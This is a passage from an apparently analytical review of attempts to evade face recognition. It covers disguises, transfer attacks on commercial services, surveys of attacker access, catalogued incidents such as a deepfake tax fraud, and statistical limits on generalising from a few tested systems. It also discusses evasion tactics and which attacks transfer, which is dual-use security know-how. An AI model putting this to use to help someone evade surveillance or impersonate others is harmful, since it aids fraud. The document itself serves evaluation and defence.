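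A disguise can perform differently once people start moving. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) began with 120 ideas for avoiding recognition and tested 50 of them in a laboratory, where 19 succeeded. They used these to develop seven disguises, which they first tested on 14 people walking. The walking test is important because the disguises came from ideas selected for their laboratory success, and any that had succeeded by luck would probably do worse when tried again. All 14 people were white, so the test gives little indication of how the disguises would work on other faces. Faces may matter, since transfer rates in the FairFace experiment varied greatly between collections of them.

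Designers who keep the disguises that work and discard the rest are also using feedback, even if they never calculate a gradient. An evader who copies a successful disguise benefits from that feedback without access to any system.

Operational evaluations are the most relevant to police and border systems, but evasion is hardest to measure in them. When a live camera raises no alert, the operator usually can't tell whether the person was absent from the watchlist or was on it and went unrecognised. Testers can solve this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and recording each time they pass the camera. To measure evasion, the same volunteers would have to pass with and without a disguise, in similar light and crowds, at the operator's normal threshold.

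Neither NIST's evaluation nor the tests on phones, access control systems and surveillance cameras measured deliberate evasion of a police or border system in live use. Operators may have run such tests privately and would have reason not to publish a disguise that worked. The published accuracy of a live system does not show how well it resists evasion, because it measures how often the system recognises people who are not trying to avoid it.

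## Surveys and incident records: what real attackers do

Researchers chose the attack in all the tests described so far. Real attackers may choose simpler ones, and they usually have no reason to publish them. Evidence about real attackers comes from security companies' data, surveys of the staff who build AI systems, and public catalogues of incidents. Most of this evidence concerns systems other than face recognition.

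### The case for simple tactics

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) built on this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that people who attack working AI systems use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give little priority to defences against the attacks in research papers.

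Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. A security company then gave them data from its detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

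They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their general expertise in phishing, not on gradients, though they could still query the detector.

The third case study describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first ones block large-scale activity, such as repeated queries. The result doesn't come back immediately, so a spammer may not know that a model examined the message.

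None of these cases involves faces, and the title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" claims more than the evidence shows. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet. For face recognition, the title is probably false if taken literally. Fawkes fits its changes to a surrogate model, so anyone who ran it used an attack from the research literature, even if they knew nothing about gradients. But its many downloads don't show how many people posted altered photographs, or whether any of them avoided a match.

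An attacker who computes no gradients may still need access to a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps those that work best, which requires a model to test them on. By contrast, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, describes the most practical attacks as blind changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. If such simple tactics work, they are evidence against the strong form of the claim.

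Full knowledge may also be less useful against a complete system than against a single model. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they carried out with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. Many weaknesses came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. An evader with only one chance at a passport gate could therefore fail despite white-box access to the recogniser.

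### What access organisations allow

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the results, but gave no access to the model or its training data. A quarter (25.1%) allowed none of this. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, which is roughly the position of someone in front of a street camera.

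Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion, and another 34.6% described one that met the conditions for black-box evasion. Of the 30 face recognition tools reviewed in 2021, 7 assumed white-box conditions.

The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number needed by 11 published black-box evasion attacks.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
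|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few organisations set a query limit in that range. Such an attack would fail against a system that accepts only 50 queries, but could run in full on the 24% of systems that accept at least 1,000.

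The survey covered AI systems of all kinds, so the percentages may be quite different for face recognition. The answers also cover only the access respondents knew about. For example, a respondent whose company refuses all queries might not consider that an attacker can buy an account with the same supplier.

Attackers may also already have a model closely related to the target, since 48.1% of the respondents took someone else's model and trained it further. Only 24.3% said they used no outside models. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer attacks against systems that give no feedback.

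### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies do not immediately need models hardened against these attacks. They consider white-box evasion impractical in most cases because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to reach the same goal. They consider evasion with partial or minimal knowledge realistic, but cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

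In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues examine eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. Most come from ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In several cases the attackers were academics, or researchers who reported the weakness to the company. One of these was a transfer attack on a deployed product. The attackers built a copy of a commercial spam filter from information that the filter left in emails, then used the copy to design messages that got through.

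Three of the eight cases concern faces. In one, academics stuck a printed pattern on a hat. Raff and colleagues object that the pattern worked much less well on other face recognition systems and that an obvious sticker may draw attention to the wearer. In another, a badly configured web service exposed a face recognition company's code and training data. This could have made white-box attacks possible, but Raff and colleagues do not report any. Only the third case, a tax fraud in China, involved using an attack to commit a crime.

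Their argument also explains why a lack of known attacks matters to operators. Suppose a model has accuracy A, hardening it lowers the accuracy by z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. If a missed attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and training costs nothing, hardening pays for itself only when

p > z / A

At the accuracies measured in *RobFR*, at least 98% for ordinary recognisers and 91% for the best hardened one, more than 7% of all inputs would have to be attacks for the hardened recogniser to be the better choice. If a missed attack were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold under the same model would be about 1 in 1,300 inputs. An operator who has never heard of a successful attack will probably assume that attacks are rarer than even that and keep the ordinary recogniser, which is easier to evade.

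### Face recognition cases in MITRE's catalogue

The tax fraud began in 2018. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients through the Shanghai tax office's system, which used face recognition to verify users. They collected $77 million. Raff and colleagues write that the attackers stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes (computer-generated images or videos of real people) to imitate a live person's responses.

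This attack was an impersonation, but AVID files it under "Adversarial Example", and PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, states that the attackers "evaded" the system and so could impersonate the victim. Security catalogues often use "evasion" for any input that misleads a model, so a count of their evasion cases would include impersonations.

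None of these accounts mentions a fitted perturbation or any knowledge of the recogniser. The attackers may not have needed either, since a good deepfake of the victim shows the victim's face. The recogniser then identifies the face correctly, and the error is in the check that a live person is present. The fraud is therefore no evidence of how much an evader needs to know.

ATLAS also contains exercises, in which security staff attack a system to test it. In PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team aimed to make the service give a particular wrong answer, despite the word "evasion" in the title. It had a valid account and could send queries, and it combined ordinary hacking methods with attacks specific to machine learning.

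A more recent exercise, which PromptRiskDB dates to October 2024, targeted the remote identity checks that banks use for new customers. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a team at the biometrics company iProov used widely available face-swapping tools to pass such a check under a false identity. The team worked in a test environment, and iProov has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the threat.

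| Case | Type | Goal | Known access or knowledge | Fitted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax fraud | Crime | Impersonation | Use of the login check | None mentioned |
| MITRE's physical attack | Exercise | A chosen wrong match | Account and queries | Probably |
| iProov's identity check | Exercise | False identity | Use of the check | None mentioned |

The only crime in the table, the tax fraud, involved impersonation. Just one case probably involved a fitted perturbation, and it was an exercise. PromptRiskDB accordingly lists physical countermeasures as "demonstrated", while it lists the method used in the tax fraud as "realized".

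### Whether a successful evasion leaves a record

Successful evasions may be missing from incident records because they produce nothing to report. The system declares no match, as it does for nearly everyone who passes a street camera, and the evader keeps quiet. Apruzzese and colleagues call finding gradient-based attacks in real data a *probatio diabolica*, the legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide. They call for research into methods that could detect such attacks afterwards.

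The less likely each case is to be discovered, the less an absence of known cases proves. Suppose 1,000 people a year evade recognition with fitted perturbations, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered. The probability that none are discovered that year is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Someone who initially considered this scenario and one with no such attacks equally likely should then lower their estimate for the first only from 50% to about 47.5%. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 100, the probability of no discoveries would be about 1 in 23,000, and the absence of known cases would be strong evidence that far fewer people were using the attack.

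Nobody has a good estimate of how likely an attack is to be noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice one on their system, but the answers were spread around the middle of the scale and too uninformative to use.

Operators are probably more likely to discover an attack if they keep the images or files they receive. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes a real incident in which a company found adversarial examples in its detector's logs. An online identity service that stores uploaded photographs could look for altered ones in the same way, though a faintly perturbed photograph looks ordinary to anyone who isn't searching for the perturbation.

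Failed attempts should also leave traces, especially if the disguise is conspicuous. If many wanted people wore face paint like the patterns tested in 2026, systems would still recognise most of them, and officers would notice the paint. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that few people use bold patterns than that few people upload faintly altered photographs. The evidence is still modest, because a catalogue contains only what someone chose to report.

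Attackers may ignore a method that would work, so even if fitted attacks are truly rare, this doesn't show that evasion requires knowledge of the target. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the easiest method that achieves their goal, and covering one's face or avoiding the camera is usually easier than designing a perturbation.

### Why impersonation comes to light more often

When an impersonator passes a check, the system records a match to a named person at a certain time, and that person can show that they were somewhere else. If the impersonator takes money or sends false invoices, the loss also gives someone a reason to investigate. In the tax fraud, a single false match could lead to many invoices, each of which might have exposed the scheme.

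Unlike impersonation, evasion usually has no victim who would report it. A missed match affects the operator, who doesn't know it happened. Investigators who later learn that a wanted person passed a camera may blame poor light or an old photograph, because systems often miss people without any attack. Incident records therefore undercount evasions relative to impersonations by an unknown factor, and the ratio between the two is weak evidence of which is easier or more common.

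Evasion is easier to discover when the evader has to enrol. Someone who applies for a second identity document under another name has to avoid a match with their own earlier photograph, and a successful application adds the altered photograph to the gallery. The authority can search that gallery again with every new recogniser, so it may discover the evasion years later.

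## How far results from a few systems can be generalised

Incident records contain little information about evasion, so claims about deployed systems have to rest mostly on tests of recognisers and products. These tests often use hundreds or thousands of photographs, but seldom more than four commercial systems. Using more photographs gives a more precise success rate for the systems tested, but estimating how often the attack would work on other systems requires testing more systems.

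### Four systems out of four

Suppose a system counts as affected if an attack evades it in more than half of attempts. Researchers draw four systems at random from all those in use, and the attack affects all four. If it affected only 47% of systems in use, the probability of it affecting all four would be 0.47⁴, or about 5%, and for any smaller share the probability would be lower. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of systems affected is therefore about 47%. When an attack affects all n systems in a random sample, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

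| Systems tested, all affected | Lower bound for the share of all systems affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Four successes out of four are therefore compatible with an attack that fails on just over half of all systems. The 2018 transfer attack by Tang and colleagues affected all four proprietary systems it was tested on. The adapted attacks that Parlayıcı and colleagues sent to Face++ and Rekognition affected both, which gives a lower bound of only 22% on the share of systems affected. Adding the two results to make six out of six would be a mistake, because the attacks were different and both tests included Face++.

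Even these bounds are too optimistic, because they assume the systems were drawn at random. Researchers test services that sell accounts to anyone, or products whose supplier agrees to cooperate. Nobody has a list of all deployed systems to draw from, and a police force's private installation has almost no chance of being selected. The tested systems may also be related. If three of four products use the same licensed recogniser, the test covers closer to two systems than four.

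Testing more photographs doesn't solve this problem. Suppose researchers want the average success rate over all systems and send n different photographs to each of k randomly chosen systems. The typical error of their estimate is

√(b²/k + w²/(kn))

Here b is the standard deviation of the success rate from one system to another, and w is the standard deviation of single attempts on one system. When half the attempts succeed, w is about 50 percentage points. If b is 20 points, a test with 100 photographs on each of two systems has a typical error of 14.6 points. With 10,000 photographs on each, the error is still 14.1 points. Dividing the original 200 attempts among eight systems would reduce the error to 7.9 points.

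### How much cloud platforms differ

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, measured how much results vary between commercial platforms. They sent altered photographs to image recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The services named the object in a photograph and, except for Google's, which did not offer this task, classified faces as male or female. Neither task is face recognition, because neither compares a face with a gallery.

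The researchers combined different surrogate models, training methods and attack methods into 180 settings, and altered 200 photographs per task in each. In the object task, the average misclassification rate was 6.4% on Alibaba's platform, 7.1% on Amazon's, 19.3% on Baidu's and 23.2% on Google's. A test on Google's platform alone would therefore have given a rate more than three times as high as a test on Alibaba's alone.

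The order of the platforms also changed with the task. Alibaba's had the lowest rate for objects but the highest for women misclassified as men (8.2%). Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the platforms by these figures. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on two platforms and below 10% on the other two, which may explain some of the differences. The rates also include photographs that a platform would have misclassified without any attack.

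They then used regression to estimate how much of the variation in these rates each factor explained. The table shows the cumulative share explained as they added factors, for surrogates from the ResNet family of networks.

| Factors included | Objects | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 64.5% | 15.0% | 35.2% |
| + training of the surrogate | 65.6% | 21.8% | 39.5% |
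| + attack method | 89.9% | 55.8% | 53.1% |
| + depth of the surrogate | 89.9% | 57.5% | 55.0% |

The platform and the attack method accounted for most of the variation, and the surrogate's training and depth accounted for little. A study that tests many surrogates on only one platform therefore leaves out one of the largest sources of variation. An attacker can choose the method but usually not the platform.

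Of six conclusions from laboratory tests that Mao and colleagues checked on the commercial platforms, one held, two held in part and three failed. The one that held was that attacks transfer better when they change an image in a single step than when they refine the change over many steps. One that failed was Demontis and colleagues' finding, from much smaller models, that simpler surrogates work better. Among four surrogates from another family of networks, VGG, the second deepest worked best on the platforms, and the other three did about equally well.

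One experiment came close to an uninformed attack. The researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a tenth of its full range, about 25 grey levels. They drew up to 1,000 random patterns for each photograph and stopped at the first one that fooled a surrogate, using the surrogate only to select a pattern. The platforms misclassified between 16.5% and 39.1% of the resulting photographs. On every platform, this rate was higher than the average the regression predicts for any of the fitted attacks made on ResNet surrogates. Faint random changes have little effect, but these were large enough to leave some visible noise. A study that allows changes this large without a random control can't show that its success came from fitting the changes to a model.

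### A grid of eight scenarios

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, list three ways in which a surrogate can differ from its target. "DUMB" stands for dataset sources, model architecture and the balance of the ground truth, meaning how evenly the training pictures are divided among the classes. The surrogate can match the target or differ from it on each, which gives eight scenarios, ranging from a match on all three to a match on none.

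The researchers collected pictures through Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained three kinds of network on each collection, at four levels of balance between the two classes, which gave 72 models. They then made attacks on each model and tried them on every model for the same task. They ran 12,960 tests in all, including some that used simple picture edits.

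Attacks transferred far better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture. On the task of telling men from women, the best method succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight scenarios. When the architectures differed, most of the fitted attacks did much worse and often almost failed. Faint changes in *FACESEC* did better than this when the attacker didn't know the target's design, but the attacker fitted each change to four networks at once, whereas Alecci and colleagues used one surrogate at a time.

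They also tried six edits that need no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. They compared each edit with each of seven fitted attacks in all eight scenarios, which gives 336 comparisons per task. The simple edit did better in 79 of them for bikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women, mostly in scenarios where the architectures differed. In roughly a quarter of the comparisons, then, an attacker would have done better to ignore the surrogate. This result doesn't apply to faint changes, because the test allowed conspicuous damage to the pictures.

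Alecci and colleagues point out that a real attacker usually doesn't know which of the eight scenarios they face. To estimate their chance of success, they would have to weight each scenario's result by its likelihood. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time when the attacker's and target's architectures match and 20% when they differ. If 30% of deployed systems use the attacker's architecture, the average success rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%. Laboratory tests can measure the two success rates, but estimating the 30% share requires knowing which systems operators have installed.

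Alecci and colleagues describe their tasks as somewhat toy-like. Sorting pictures into two classes also differs from comparing embeddings, and class balance has no direct equivalent in a recogniser that must handle people it has never seen. A grid for face recognition would need other conditions, such as whether the attacker knows each of the recogniser, the front end, the threshold and the gallery, which would give 16 scenarios. *FACESEC* tested combinations of knowledge of the design and knowledge of the training data, and Parlayıcı and colleagues tested combinations of alignment and surrogate choice, so each covered only a small part of such a grid.

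### From one frame to a whole visit

Even a success rate measured on the system in question may differ from the rate at which people get past its camera. Suppose a disguise evades recognition in 90% of video frames, the camera records 20 frames of the wearer, and a single match raises an alert. If the frames are independent, the chance of never being matched is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a 90% chance of passing, the disguise would have to work in about 99.5% of frames.

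Real frames are not independent. At 20 frames per second, all 20 fall within one second, during which the light and head angle may hardly change. If the frames were effectively identical, the wearer would pass 90% of the time. In a less extreme case, the disguise might work in every frame on half of all visits and in 80% of frames on the other half, when the light is worse. The average is still 90% per frame, and the chance of passing is about 51%.

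Differences between frames can also work against the evader. If the disguise always fails in the two frames in which the wearer passes under a lamp, and always works in the other 18, its success rate per frame is again 90%, but the wearer is recognised on every visit. A rate of 90% per frame is therefore compatible with any rate per visit from 0% to 90%. Researchers have to count the visits in which the wearer avoids recognition to find the rate per visit.

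The alert rule matters just as much. In two of the physical tests, the system raised an alert only after recognising the wearer in seven frames. If the disguise fails independently in 10% of frames, the chance of at least seven failures in 20 frames, and therefore of an alert, is about 0.2%. Under the first rule, the same disguise almost always led to an alert.

If a system accepts a single match, extra frames help an impersonator and harm an evader. An impersonator who matches the person they are imitating in 10% of independent frames has an 88% chance of at least one match in 20 frames.

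Storing several photographs of a person in the gallery has a similar effect, because each gives the system another chance to find a match. If an altered photograph has a 90% chance of avoiding a match with each of five stored photographs, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 59% chance of avoiding all five. In practice the outcomes are correlated, because a change that moves the altered photograph's embedding far from one stored photograph of the person will usually move it far from the others. The true figure is therefore probably between 59% and 90%. It could be lower if one stored photograph closely resembles the altered one in pose and lighting, because that photograph alone may produce a match.

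Some early researchers tested against several pictures of the same person. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, LowKey's developers searched a gallery of other photographs of the same person and checked whether that person came first or among the first 50 results. Later research largely abandoned such tests.

### Traffic-sign attacks on four vehicles

Research on traffic sign recognition in cars provides a precedent for retesting laboratory attacks on products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether published attacks work on commercial vehicles in general.

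The researchers chose three attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the camera. All three had transferred between public models in physical tests. They made each attack with two surrogates and tried the six versions on four recent vehicle models, without access to the vehicles' software. One vehicle could read both stop signs and speed limit signs, and the others could each read only one of the two, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and vehicle. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

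Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid a stop sign from the same vehicle and worked in all three runs. The vehicles recognised every unaltered sign, so ordinary misses do not explain the successes.

The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work best in the retest. The two successes came from attacks with published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The third attack, with a published rate of 89.8%, failed on all four vehicles, although its developers had reported fooling a commercial vehicle of an unnamed model.

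One possible reason is that three of the four vehicles remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as one second, and still had it in memory a minute later. To hide a sign from such a vehicle, an attack has to work throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n stretches and estimate the success rate of the whole attack as

(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

Here f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames in which the attack works in each stretch, d is the length of the approach, v is the vehicle's speed, and t is the time the vehicle needs to register a sign. The exponent is the number of chances to register the sign in each stretch. This is the same calculation as for the 20 frames, except that the success rate can differ between stretches.

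An attack's success rate per frame can be much higher than its success rate over a whole approach. With full knowledge of the model, one attack worked in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames at a distance of 5 to 10 metres, and its estimated success rate over the whole approach was 6.6%. For the three attacks on models they were not fitted to, the average fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% per approach. An alert from a face recognition camera works much like the vehicle's memory, because it remains even if the next frame fails to match. But the formula treats the chances of success as independent, so it may underestimate attacks whose successes tend to occur together.

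The long memory of some vehicles doesn't explain the results well. The one vehicle that no longer had the sign in memory when the researchers checked after 20 seconds resisted every attack, while the only vehicle that any attack fooled kept signs in memory for a minute. The vehicles' recognition models presumably differ in other ways that an outsider can't see. The low test speed may also have contributed to the results. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which gave the cameras far longer to read each sign than they would have on a road.

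The 30 combinations also involve only four vehicles, so the sample is smaller than it appears. Wang and colleagues report that the overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, but only one of the four vehicles was vulnerable to any of the attacks. Even if the four had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a true share of vulnerable vehicles anywhere from less than 1% to about 81%.

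One study of sign-reading systems in cars estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure adds up the sales of five brands, but the study tested vehicles from only four of them and does not identify which four. Depending on which brand was left out, the four tested brands account for roughly 19% to 30% of sales. The estimate also assumes that every car a brand sells has the same system as the one tested. Still, weighting results by sales is useful, and few studies of face recognition attempt anything comparable.

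The 6.67% figure can't be applied to face recognition, where the adapted digital attacks did much better on two commercial services. Researchers could copy the study's design, in which one team tries each of several published attacks on several products and includes every failure in the result.

### What a study has to state

Readers can apply a result to systems outside the test only if the study gives enough detail for them to judge how similar those systems are to the ones tested. They need at least eight pieces of information to do this.

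- Access: what the attackers knew about the target, how many queries they sent, and whether they used the answers to improve the attack. The term "black-box" does not settle any of these.
- The front end: how the system found, aligned and resized each face, and whether it did so on the altered photograph. A mismatch here can more than halve a success rate.
- The threshold, together with the false accept rate that the researchers measured at that threshold, using the same kind of photographs and the same front end.
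- The gallery: how many people it held, how many pictures it held of the evader and how old they were, and whether the altered photograph was compared with its own original.
- Controls: how often the system missed the same people without an attack, and how often it missed them with an unfitted change of the same size. For a worn disguise, the equivalent is a plain version that covers the same part of the face.
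- The system's version and the date of the test, since suppliers can replace a recogniser without notice. If a service doesn't reveal its version, researchers can keep a fixed set of unaltered photographs and submit them again later. A change in the scores would show that the service has changed.
- The number of systems, with a separate result for each one and a note of any that share a supplier. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested statistical significance for each recogniser separately, because an average over four can hide one on which the effect is absent.
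- Failures, including products on which the attack never worked and photographs that the service rejected. Suppose a team tries an attack on six randomly chosen products and reports only the two it affected. A reader who sees two out of two would calculate a lower bound of 22% for the share of systems affected, but the correct bound for two out of six is about 6%.
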